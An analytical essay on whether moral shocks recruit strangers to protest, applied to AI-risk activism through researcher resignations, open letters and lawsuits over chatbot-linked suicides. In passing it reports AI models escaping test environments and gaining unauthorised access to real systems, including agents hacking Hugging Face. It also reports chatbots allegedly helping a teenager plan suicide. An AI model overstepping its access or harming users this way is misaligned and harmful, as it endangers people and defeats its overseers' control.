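# Moral shocks and activism on AI risk

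## What is a moral shock, and does it really recruit strangers?

A moral shock is an event or piece of information that outrages a person so much that she leans toward political protest, whether or not she knows anyone in the movement. The American sociologist James Jasper developed the idea in the 1990s from his studies of animal rights and anti-nuclear protesters. Other scholars have since used it to explain why people joined campaigns against slavery, abortion and racism. The most disputed part of the idea is the suggestion that a movement can mobilize complete strangers, moving them from holding an opinion to acting on it with others.

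Whether Jasper was right matters to campaigners on artificial intelligence (AI). Some of them worry about extinction risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI escapes human control and kills everyone. That harm hasn't happened, so these campaigners have no photographs of it or victims to show the public.

### Friends and strangers

For much of the twentieth century, scholars explained protest by emotion, usually in a way that disparaged protesters. In their accounts, crowds swept people up or inner troubles drove them to protest. *Passionate Politics* (Goodwin, Jasper and Polletta, 2001) recounts that by the early 1970s many sociologists had taken part in the movements they studied or sympathised with them. They rejected this disparaging view, but they also stopped using emotion to explain protest. They described protesters as sensible people pursuing their interests, who needed money,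 organisation and an opportunity to act. *Emotions and Social Movements* (Goodwin and Jasper, 2006) reports that these sociologists treated grievances as more or less constant, so anger about injustice could not explain why some people acted and others stayed at home.

Acquaintance seemed to explain recruitment much better. There is good evidence for network recruitment, which means joining a movement through friends, family or groups one already belongs to. Klandermans and Oegema found in 1987 that the vast majority of the Dutch public supported the ideals of the peace movement, but only a tiny share took part. Participation depended on whether a person had ties to participants who asked her to come. Stefaan Walgrave, a political scientist at the University of Antwerp, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review it is well established that people join far more readily when someone they know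 asks. Goodwin and colleagues point out that a person may accept a friend's invitation to a rally because she likes the friend or fears the friend's disapproval.

Many of the animal rights activists Jasper studied did not fit this pattern because they had joined as strangers. Corey Lee Wrenn, now a sociologist who studies the movement, describes a similar experience in *A Month of Vegan Research* (2013). She grew up in a rural Appalachian town where animal rights was a thoroughly alien idea. At 13, she was watching a cooking show with her mother when the host visited a butcher's shop with pigs' heads hanging from the ceiling. She realized where meat came from and immediately became vegetarian. Soon afterwards she wrote to People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), a large campaign group, which sent her more shocking pictures and information, and she decided to go vegan the day she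 left home.

No friend recruited her. An organisation did have to exist, though, with an address to write to and something to send back.

### From shock to protest

Jasper (1997), in *The Art of Moral Protest*, defines a moral shock as an unexpected event or piece of news that outrages a person so much that she "becomes inclined toward political action". This can happen "with or without" the personal ties that earlier theorists had emphasised. Someone who feels this inclination may not go on to protest or join a group. Personal ties may also still matter, since Jasper denied only that they are indispensable.

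He also insisted that a shock needs cognitive, moral and emotional parts if it is to lead to protest. When Wrenn saw the pigs' heads, she had to understand what she was looking at and connect it with her own dinner, which is the cognitive part. She also had to judge it wrong, which the butcher, who saw the same heads every day, presumably did not. And she had to feel that judgement strongly. Goodwin and Jasper compare the feeling to vertigo or nausea. Someone who feels sick but cannot say what is wrong has nothing to protest about, and calm disapproval can last for years without leading to action.

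Organisers who want to reach strangers have to get all of this across quickly, without a friend there to explain it. This is why Jasper was interested in condensing symbols, which are images, phrases or people that convey a whole moral argument at once. He and his co-author Jane Poulsen argued that the most effective shocks reach people through such symbols.

The list below condenses Jasper's account into five steps. The numbering and the order are not his.

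1. A surprise. An event or a fact suggests to a person that the world is not as she thought.
2. A value already held. The surprise offends something she cared about beforehand.
3. Outrage, and not only dread. Outrage is moral anger at a wrong for which she can blame someone; dread is fear of a coming harm.
4. Someone to blame. She can name a person, company or government that did the wrong or allowed it.
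5. A way to act. She sees something she could do with others, and some chance that it would matter.

An unexpected change in a person's surroundings can arouse both dread and outrage, so the difference between them is easy to miss. Goodwin and Jasper observe that dread can paralyse people, whereas anger can become the basis of mobilization, and that activists therefore work hard to stir up anger and suggest targets for it.

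The sociologist William Gamson, whom Goodwin and Jasper cite on this point, thought that people need a concrete target for their anger, even when it has little to do with the real causes of their hardship. Organisers may then exaggerate what individuals did and neglect the wider system those individuals work in. Gamson's experiments also suggest that the order of the list is not strict. He and his collaborators exposed ordinary people to misconduct by authority figures, and the participants turned hostile to the authority before they had a worked-out view of the injustice.

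In *Las emociones y los movimientos sociales*, the Spanish translation of his 2011 review, Jasper (2012) suggests that confidently expecting to have an impact may be the greatest incentive to act. He describes hope for change and distress about the present as the two poles of a "moral battery", and says the contrast between them supplies the energy for action.

### Asking activists why they joined

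The main evidence that moral shocks recruit strangers comes from *Recruiting Strangers and Friends* (Jasper and Poulsen, 1995), which surveyed animal rights and anti-nuclear protesters and had them rate possible reasons for their involvement. Fewer of the animal rights protesters than the anti-nuclear protesters said that family, friends or earlier activism in other causes mattered. They had often joined directly in response to words and pictures that shocked them. Jasper and Poulsen concluded that there are two mechanisms of recruitment, one mainly through appeals to newcomers and the other through existing networks. They added that a moral shock may be necessary where networks are missing.

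The survey is valuable because it compares two groups of activists. The anti-nuclear protesters gave friends more of the credit than the animal rights protesters did, which counts against the objection that activists everywhere prefer to credit their conscience over their friends.

It is still a survey of people who had already joined, asking why they did. It leaves out everyone who saw the same pictures, felt sick and did nothing, so it cannot show how often a shock leads people to join. It also depends on memory, and people probably remember shocks better than other influences. The philosopher Katie Stockdale argues in *Moral Shock* (2022) that people remember shocking experiences vividly, mull them over and recount them to others. If so, an activist may well recall the photograph and forget the colleague who mentioned the meeting. Wrenn's story has the same weakness, because it is an adult's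 account of an afternoon when she was 13, and she has since written professionally about moral shocks.

A later survey shows how much the answers depend on the wording of the question. Lowe and Ginsberg's *Animal Rights as a Post-Citizenship Movement* (2002) surveyed 105 people at a large animal rights conference in Virginia in 2000. Asked how they had come to the cause, only 9% said that friends or family had influenced them later in life, and another 4% said their families had raised them to support it. About a quarter reported a sudden conversion, while 58% had come to it gradually because of things they read or saw.

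That seems to count against networks, and it doesn't give shocks much support either. But Lowe and Ginsberg also asked which influences had helped people take their first step, and 35% gave some credit to friends and 59% to membership of a group. When asked what works on other people, 83% named friends. Perhaps years of campaigning had taught them how recruitment usually happens, or perhaps people like to think that principle mattered more in their own case than in other people's. The typical respondent had spent ten or eleven years in the movement, long enough for memories of joining to change, and the sample consisted of people committed enough to attend a conference lasting several days. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that reading often brings people into a movement, but much less often through a single shock.

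### Shocks among people who already cared

Sharon Erickson Nepstad and Christian Smith, in a chapter of Goodwin and colleagues' book, studied a movement in which shocks and personal ties worked together. In the 1980s thousands of Americans campaigned against their government's part in the civil wars of Nicaragua, El Salvador and Guatemala. Some travelled to war zones or illegally sheltered refugees. Many were churchgoers, and Nepstad and Smith used survey data and nearly sixty interviews with activists to find out why.

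About 3,900 North American missionaries served in Central America between 1959 and the start of the Reagan presidency, most of them among the poor, and many came home and told their congregations what they had seen. Later, Salvadoran and Guatemalan refugees told their own stories at churches as they moved through a network that sheltered them from deportation. More than 45 churches and synagogues had joined the network by the beginning of 1983. Religious teaching on peace and justice gave the listeners a reason to think the matter concerned them.

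The shocks reached people who had been prepared by all this. In January 1984 a commando team with CIA support mined Nicaragua's harbours, and the mines killed or injured seventeen people. Nine months later the press reported on CIA manuals for the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. One of them gave lessons in selective assassination and became known as "The CIA's Murder Manual", a compact condensing symbol for campaigners. In September 1987 a train at a naval weapons station in California ran over Brian Willson, a Vietnam veteran who was blockading arms shipments, and severed both his legs. Ten thousand protesters gathered in response, and others blockaded the tracks for more than two years.

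Nepstad and Smith describe these shocks as intensifying existing outrage. They also show that the ties helped settle who was to blame. The White House blamed Soviet and Cuban-style communism for the wars, whereas the missionaries blamed the Reagan administration. Congregations knew and trusted the missionaries. Without that trust, the same headlines could have led people to the opposite conclusion, as they apparently did for many on the Christian right, who supported Reagan's policy.

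So these people were not complete strangers. Many may have known nobody in the peace movement, but they knew witnesses and victims, or felt that they did. The study shares a limit with the 1995 survey. It interviewed activists but not the churchgoers who heard the same sermons and stayed home.

Other cases are closer to Jasper's original claim. Goodwin and Jasper cite Kristin Luker's research on *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court decision that established a right to abortion. The decision shocked certain women, mainly Catholic housewives, into lives of activism. They also cite Michael Young on the American evangelicals who began to demand an immediate end to slavery in the 1830s. These evangelicals had weak or no personal ties to enslaved people, and even less contact with them than the churchgoers had with Central Americans. But in Young's account, their religion had already changed so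 that they saw slavery itself as a sin.

### What shocking pictures do to everyone else

Surveys of activists leave a gap that Marie Mika partly filled by showing PETA advertisements to focus groups drawn from the general public. As Jasper summarises her 2006 study, the strong images and rhetoric that bring a few people into activism can put off or even annoy the majority. The advertisements often clashed with participants' beliefs about religion or the nation, and PETA made this worse by invoking those beliefs superficially. In terms of the five steps, the pictures surprised participants but did not fit their values.

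Shocks may still recruit despite Mika's result, because a movement can grow by winning over a small minority of viewers. But the result does show that shocks have a drawback that a count of recruits will miss. Wrenn (2013), in *Resonance of Moral Shocks in Abolitionist Animal Rights Advocacy*, reviewed the wider literature and also questioned how well depictions of suffering work, disagreeing with a writer who had criticized one wing of the movement for using them too little. Wrenn interviewed 25 people, and the established activists among them mostly avoided such material themselves.

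Daniel Wisneski and Linda Skitka came nearest to a controlled test in *Moralization Through Moral Shock* (2017). They showed people pictures of aborted foetuses, other disgusting pictures or neutral ones, sometimes too briefly for conscious notice, and measured how much moral conviction people attached to their position on abortion. Only the abortion pictures strengthened that conviction, and only when people consciously saw them. This supports Jasper's view that a shock needs a cognitive part, since disgusting pictures unrelated to abortion had no such effect. It fits less well with his emphasis on outrage, because in the second of their two studies disgust explained the effect and anger did not. Wisneski and Skitka measured moral conviction, not whether people went on to protest.

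Jasper has become more cautious. In the 2011 review he writes that shocks only clarify or activate people's underlying values and do not change them, and that a shock is more often one part of a path toward activism than a single great leap. He also accepts a suggestion by Deborah Gould, who studied gay and lesbian activism, that some shocks mainly radicalise people who are already involved. These changes are sensible, but they make the theory somewhat less appealing, because a shock that needs the right values in advance and further steps afterwards can hardly replace everything that networks do.

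Goodwin and colleagues complain that older theorists could identify protesters' emotions only through the actions those emotions were meant to explain. A propensity to violence, for example, could be recognised only after violence had occurred. The same complaint applies to the definition of a moral shock. If the term covers only events that incline people toward politics, then moral shocks incline people toward politics by definition. To test the claim fairly, researchers have to identify the shocking event first and then count both the people who acted and those who did not.

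### Must a shock come as a surprise?

Stockdale avoids that circle by defining moral shock without reference to protest, as the emotional response to an intensely bewildering event of moral significance. She also disputes the assumption, which Jasper shares, that the event must be unexpected. Two people might be equally sure that Donald Trump will soon post something offensive, yet when he does, one is still bewildered and the other is numb. Their expectations were the same, so expectation cannot explain the difference. In her view, the shock depends on how well a person has prepared emotionally, either by deliberate effort or through long exposure.

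She argues from examples, many of them her own, and offers her claims about the effects of shock as hypotheses, but they are still relevant to the five steps. The surprise in the first step doesn't have to come from new information, since a person can predict a disaster for years and still be unprepared when it comes. Repetition, however, can weaken the reaction.

Stockdale also doubts that shock leads smoothly to anger. Shock can leave people speechless and unable to act, and it can delay or prevent anger. Patrisse Khan-Cullors, a co-founder of Black Lives Matter, describes in her memoir how she left the courtroom where a judge had sentenced her severely ill brother to life in prison. She was silent and stunned at first, and became angry only after a while. A person who freezes like this may need somebody to talk to before she does anything political, so friends may still play a part in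 recruiting her.

### Grievances, trigger events and warning shots

The terms "moral shock" and "suddenly imposed grievance" often describe the same incidents. The sociologist Edward Walsh wrote of "suddenly imposed grievances" after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Such grievances fall on people whom an event directly harms or endangers, such as the plant's neighbours, who worried about their health and homes. A moral shock can affect someone far away who has nothing at stake. Nepstad and Smith distinguish the terms somewhat differently. They think Walsh's term implies a cognitive response to a dramatic event, and Jasper's term, "moral shock", adds the emotion.

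A trigger event is a widely publicised, shocking incident that makes a social problem vivid to the public. The term describes an event's effect on public attention, whereas a moral shock happens to a person. The mining of the harbours was national news, but it moved some congregations far more than it did the country as a whole. A private experience such as Wrenn's can be a moral shock without having any public effect.

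In debates on AI, a warning shot is a harmful or alarming incident that people expect to raise concern about larger disasters. It matters because people infer from a small harm now that a much greater one could come later, and that inference leads most naturally to dread. Whether it also leads to outrage depends on whether people see a wrong in the incident itself and someone to blame for it. An accident that hurts nobody and has no clear culprit could frighten many people without giving them anyone to protest against.

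## Did resignations and open letters about AI move people to act?

When a researcher leaves an AI company and warns that the technology could kill everyone, the harm is a prediction, and the news is that someone who knows the technology well has become afraid of it. Five such departures made headlines between 2023 and 2026, and the last reached an enormous audience. Tens of thousands of people also signed open letters with similar warnings. There is much less evidence that any of these warnings brought strangers into a movement.

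### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, the technique behind modern chatbots. In an interview published by the New York Times on 1 May 2023, he said he had left Google, at 75, to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it otherwise. He worried about misinformation and misuse of AI, and feared that machines cleverer than people would seek control because control helps with almost any other goal. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, quotes him as saying that humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence".

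Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) described sounding the alarm about AI as already "a popular pastime" by then, but noted that insiders' concerns drew particular attention. People expect inventors to defend their inventions, and Hinton had little to gain by disowning the work that made him famous. He had also stopped believing that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. His nickname, the "godfather of AI", made him a ready condensing symbol, because headline writers could use it to convey in a few words that a technology's creator had come to fear it.

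The warning also touched a value that people already held, since almost everyone wants to go on living. But wanting to survive is different from thinking that someone has behaved badly, and Hinton discouraged people from thinking that. The only person he plainly reproached was himself, and he had already resigned. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* reported that when the New York Times implied he had left to criticise Google, he replied that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI. According to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, he believed that Google had acted responsibly. Two days after the interview, he told a conference that competition between companies and between countries made the development of AI inevitable. Royle (2023), in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*, quotes a sharper remark, that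 Google had a legal duty to its shareholders and not to all people. Even then, he said the company was behaving as well as anyone could expect under capitalism.

Hinton also asked little of the public. He came nearest to a demand when he said that companies should not "scale this up more" until they understood whether they could control it, a line quoted in the headline of PC Gamer's *'Godfather of Deep Learning' quits Google and warns of AI dangers*. He told the Guardian that he was "not a policy guy" and wished he had a remedy as simple as telling people to stop burning carbon. He thought it might be rational to stop developing AI but naive to expect it. IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton* reported later remarks in which he called slowing AI down "not feasible" and "not the main point".

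Anyone who read all this had good reason for dread but hardly anyone to be angry with. Hinton claimed he was getting a request to talk every two minutes, and he planned to advise Senator Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk and the White House. Two years later, *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a Waging Nonviolence article by the protest research group Social Change Lab, tried to explain why there was still no mass movement. The group wrote that Hinton's warning might have seemed enough to start one, but "that news cycle moved on".

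### From Sutskever to Coxon

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, resigned in May 2024, six months after he and other board members briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. In public he expressed confidence that the company would build safe AI, so outsiders had to guess at his reasons. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI with him, left the same week and was blunter. He blamed the company, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The post drew 6.1 million views, but much of the public took the boardroom drama for an internal company matter, according to the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Leike soon joined Anthropic, a rival company, and Sutskever founded another, but angry readers did not have those options.

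Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter declaring that "the world is in peril" from AI and "a whole series of interconnected crises". Gizmodo complained that he explained the peril only with a footnote about a "poly-crisis". Armageddon Prose's *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns* quotes his most pointed line, "We constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but the letter did not specify what Anthropic had set aside. It had about a million views and 5,000 reposts in two days.

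Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In seven posts on X he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Leike's, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), though a view means only that the post appeared on somebody's screen.

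Coxon came closer than Hinton to arousing outrage. He named two companies and called both irresponsible. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes him accusing executives of choosing sensible-sounding words for the press while admitting their fear in private. A reader who doubts that AI will kill anyone can still resent that. Then Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI behave as intended, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found such replies more shocking than the resignation, and his title is a clear example of outrage at a specific target.

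The accusation was limited, though. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. He also said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he worried Anthropic would compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he had not seen it do so.

In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Emily Forlini (2026) describes a friend, an arts reporter, who asked in a group chat about "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". Jasper's theory is about strangers like her, but Coxon offered no answer to her question. He mainly appealed to fellow researchers, urging them to call for different conditions. According to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, he thought that preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary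 ban on improving AI models. But Forlini objects that he proposed no legislation and published no documents, and she expects him to create more anxiety than change. Other people on social media suggested calling one's legislators.

Politicians responded within days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate came to support the same legislation, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building AI.

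### Was it the shock or the timing?

Hinton was far more eminent than Coxon and had given much the same warning three years earlier. Lichtenberg's explanation is that the audience had changed. In May 2023 people were mostly astonished by chatbots, and there was no backlash for Hinton's warning to draw on. Several pollsters found that in February and March 2026 American opinion turned against data centres, the large computing sites that AI needs. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year.

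If Lichtenberg is right, a shock does little by itself. Similar words from better-known people had failed to have this effect, and a campaigner could not have produced it in 2023 by finding a better phrase. This is a problem for anyone who hopes the next resignation will replace organising. It is easier to reconcile with Jasper's current view that shocks activate values people already have.

However, people can oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills without caring about extinction, and polls on data centres cannot show whether the same people spread Coxon's posts. Other things had changed too. PBS notes that during the summer OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Forlini thinks one of these incidents, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face,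 gave the public a tangible example of AI going rogue. Coxon was also clearer than Sharma, and his colleagues backed him up within hours. Nobody can isolate the effect of the backlash from only five cases that differ in so many ways.

Luck may also have mattered. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can start with something as trivial as which accounts share a post first, and it can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore poor evidence that he was more convincing than Hinton.

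### The open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter. Citing "profound risks to society and humanity", it asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, but they did not. Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among more than 1,100 early signatories, and the total had passed 27,000 by the time Brown wrote about Hinton, who did not sign.

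The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, followed in May 2023 with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no demands that the signatories would have to meet. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 800 people had signed the call when it was published, including Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

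In the major letter of 2026, published in July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg reports that they did so after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment.

Signing any of these is weak evidence of mobilization. A signature takes a minute and commits the signer to nothing further, whereas a march takes a day and membership of a group exposes a person to more requests. A count of signatures measures something closer to support than participation, and support can be far more widespread, as it was in the Dutch peace movement. Organisers also tend to collect early signatures from people they know, so a list of experts may reflect personal ties more than shock. The employees' letter deserves somewhat more weight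 because people who criticise their employer's industry may face consequences at work, though the risk is smaller when the founders sign too.

### Did public interest last?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that prominent warnings about extinction had not mobilized the public. They compared worldwide searches for "AI extinction", "AI regulation" and "AI suicide" from August 2021 to September 2025 on Google Trends, which shows a search term's popularity relative to the highest point on the chart. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the one-sentence statement came out, but remained very low throughout. An international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November had little effect. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered a teenager's suicide after conversations with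 a chatbot. The paper also cites polls in which about 60% of people consistently said they were concerned about losing control of AI, so the warnings don't seem to have raised that figure either.

These charts are decent evidence of curiosity but poor evidence of activism. Someone whom Hinton had frightened might have searched for his name, or for a group to join, and would not appear in them. One very large peak also makes the rest of a chart look flat. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that searches are volatile and do not necessarily predict sustained mobilization, and they recommend using donation or membership data instead. They also tested messages on 1,063 Americans, and extinction came last of six themes.

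The events of 2026 contradict part of this account. An explicit warning of extinction did reach a mass audience, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report a surge in public attention, which chief executives increased by calling for a slowdown themselves. But they wrote only a week after Coxon's posts, too soon to show whether interest would last, and in the newsletter of the organisation behind the May 2023 statement. On the same day, Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, still described a struggle to turn warnings into action.

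Some people protested against AI in 2026. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes protests in India, Britain and France. Posters at such protests showed killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. Because the grievances were so mixed, it would be rash to credit the protests to researchers who resigned.

The warnings of 2023 have a similar problem, because they coincided with the products they were about. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023, about a week before the pause letter and seven weeks before Hinton's interview. Millions of people were seeing for themselves what the technology could do, so if they grew more worried that spring, the chatbots may have been the reason. The same progress had alarmed Hinton. The search peak in late May is easier to attribute to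 a warning because it came at the same time as the statement, but it was brief.

### Officials and executives

Resignations and open letters may have moved officials more than the public. Some AI policy researchers use the term "risk awareness moment" for the point after which enough of the relevant people are worried about extreme risks that drastic measures become possible, though not inevitable. Those people may be voters, a few hundred officials or the staff of a laboratory. The response to Hinton's warning fits this reading fairly well. The White House wanted his advice, and within six months the British government had convened the summit at Bletchley Park, while the public searched online for other things. The absence of a culprit matters less with officials, because an official who feels only dread can still order an inquiry or draft a bill.

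The timing again makes it hard to say how much the warnings contributed. The chief executives of four AI companies met White House officials three days after Hinton's interview, but the meeting was probably already being planned before the interview. The senators were more clearly reacting to Coxon, but they were also responding to voters who had turned against data centres, and their support may not be enough to pass a bill.

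Luccioni and LaCroix interpret alarm about AI less favorably, as an inverted moral panic. In a classic moral panic, as the sociologist Stanley Cohen described it, the press exaggerates a small incident, and politicians and other authorities then condemn a marginal group as a threat to society. With AI, they argue, the people raising the alarm include the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the companies that build it, who direct the alarm at an imagined future version of their own product. They argue that this advertises the product's power and draws attention away from present harms such as pollution and the strain on electricity grids. It can also justify licensing rules that small competitors cannot afford.

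This description fits the May 2023 statement better than the resignations. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested and told Axios that he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation, although he still held shares in OpenAI. An executive who profits from a warning may still be right, and calling the fear "panic" assumes that it exceeds the danger, which is in dispute.

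Luccioni and LaCroix are more persuasive about blame. They argue that when people talk about AI as an independent agent that might escape, they lose sight of the companies that chose to build and release it. They think this happened after the Hugging Face attack, when talk of "rogue" agents made OpenAI's security failures look like unpredictable behaviour by software. A warning phrased that way is more likely to arouse dread than outrage, though Newport blamed Anthropic after hearing its own staff describe the danger.

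## Do deaths linked to chatbots mobilize people, and against what?

When a family blames a chatbot for a death, the public can identify a victim and a company, which it cannot do with a forecast of extinction. Bereaved parents have sued AI companies, testified to the US Senate and helped change the law. But they have mostly asked for safer products, and there is little evidence that many people without a similar loss have joined them.

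### Three deaths and many lawsuits

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a father of two, whom it called Pierre to protect his family. He had become desperately anxious about climate change and spent six weeks confiding in a chatbot on an app called Chai. His widow said he would still be alive without the chatbot. The app's makers said they had since added a message offering help to users who mentioned suicide. Belgian academics published an open letter about manipulative AI, but the family stayed anonymous, so campaigners had no real name or photograph to turn into a condensing symbol.

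Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. She alleged that the product drew children into intense emotional and sexual exchanges and failed to respond properly when her son expressed suicidal thoughts. Character.AI said it was heartbroken, pointed to new safety features and argued in court that the constitutional right to free speech covered the chatbot's words. Google said it had not designed or run the product. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. The companies later settled (The Contentious Politics of AI Network, *Monthly contestation updates*, 2026), so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

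Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT, which he first used for schoolwork, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide. They also allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week to beat a Google product to market. OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied causing it. It said Adam had broken its terms of use, he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, and the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

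Many more cases followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, reviewed eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs, nearly all from one week in October 2026. The same week, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that late in the year, families in a San Francisco courtroom were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible.

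### Who joined?

These cases fit most of the five steps drawn from Jasper's account. Few parents expected a homework aid to play a part in a suicide, and almost everyone believes that adults should protect children. The families also accuse a company of a specific wrong, such as releasing a product before it was safe, and such an accusation invites outrage more than dread. Tech Justice Law's announcement opens with a bereaved parent's complaint that OpenAI may talk to children while "I can no longer talk to mine".

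The fifth step, a way to act, fits poorly. Garcia and the Raines could sue, and senators wanted to hear from them. Someone who had only read about Adam could delete an app, watch her own children more closely or write to a legislator, but none of these would bring her into a group.

The parents are weak evidence for Jasper's claim about strangers, because they were harmed directly. Their grievance is closer to what Walsh called a suddenly imposed grievance. The groups around them are also weak evidence. Etienne Brisson, a young Canadian, started the Human Line Project, a support network for people harmed by chatbots, after someone close to him had a breakdown. Common Sense Media, which has pressed for laws on companion chatbots, had campaigned on children and screens for two decades before these deaths.

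News coverage may have recruited bereaved parents who knew nobody in the campaign. A mother who has lost a child might read about the Raines, recognise the pattern and call the same lawyers, which would help explain why the suits multiplied. Many of the animal rights activists Jasper studied also knew nobody in their movement, but unlike them she would have a loss of her own. Parents of living teenagers are a better test of whether the deaths mobilize people who have not had such a loss. About 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion, so many parents have reason to worry. To find out whether the deaths moved them to act, researchers would have to ask new members of these campaigns why they joined and whom they already knew.

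The campaigns against OpenAI in early 2026 suggest that other grievances drew more people into activism than deaths linked to chatbots did. According to the Contentious Politics of AI Network, QuitGPT launched its boycott of ChatGPT over donations to Donald Trump, and the British group Pull the Plug put up posters at OpenAI's London office to protest the company's part in AI-powered warfare.

### What the families asked for

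In September 2025 Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified before a Senate subcommittee, as did Garcia and an anonymous mother from Texas. Raine said that OpenAI should either guarantee ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model his son had used. This was a drastic demand by product-safety standards, but it concerned a single product already on sale. The Raine family's lawsuit asks for damages, age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm.

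Lawmakers and companies responded in similar terms. In October 2025 California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children that they are talking to software. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. OpenAI announced parental controls within about a week of the Raines' lawsuit, and Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat that November. The companies also faced other pressures, including a federal inquiry, but the timing makes it likely that the families' cases influenced them.

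The attorneys general have continued in this direction. Bernard and Hendrix report that many of their accusations echo earlier ones against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which settled in August 2026. The eight states also share lawyers and long identical passages, so their suits look more like one coordinated action than eight separate reactions to a shock. In November, Oregon alleged that poor age checks and parental controls had contributed to a school shooting in British Columbia, according to EconoTimes' *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit*. The Contentious Politics of AI Network says that OpenAI employees wanted to report the suspect's writings to the authorities but that their bosses decided against it. An accusation like that gives people someone to blame for deaths well beyond one family, but Oregon's complaint is about protecting minors.

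OpenAI could meet nearly all of these demands and keep training more powerful models for adults. Not all of the new rules are a response to the deaths. Britain's government promised to bring chatbots under its Online Safety Act after a scandal in which Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of real people, including children.

### Which harms make people willing to act?

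Social Change Lab, which had earlier asked why AI had no mass movement, set out to compare the harms directly. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group complained of a "mobilization gap" between worry and participation. It planned to measure both what people said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

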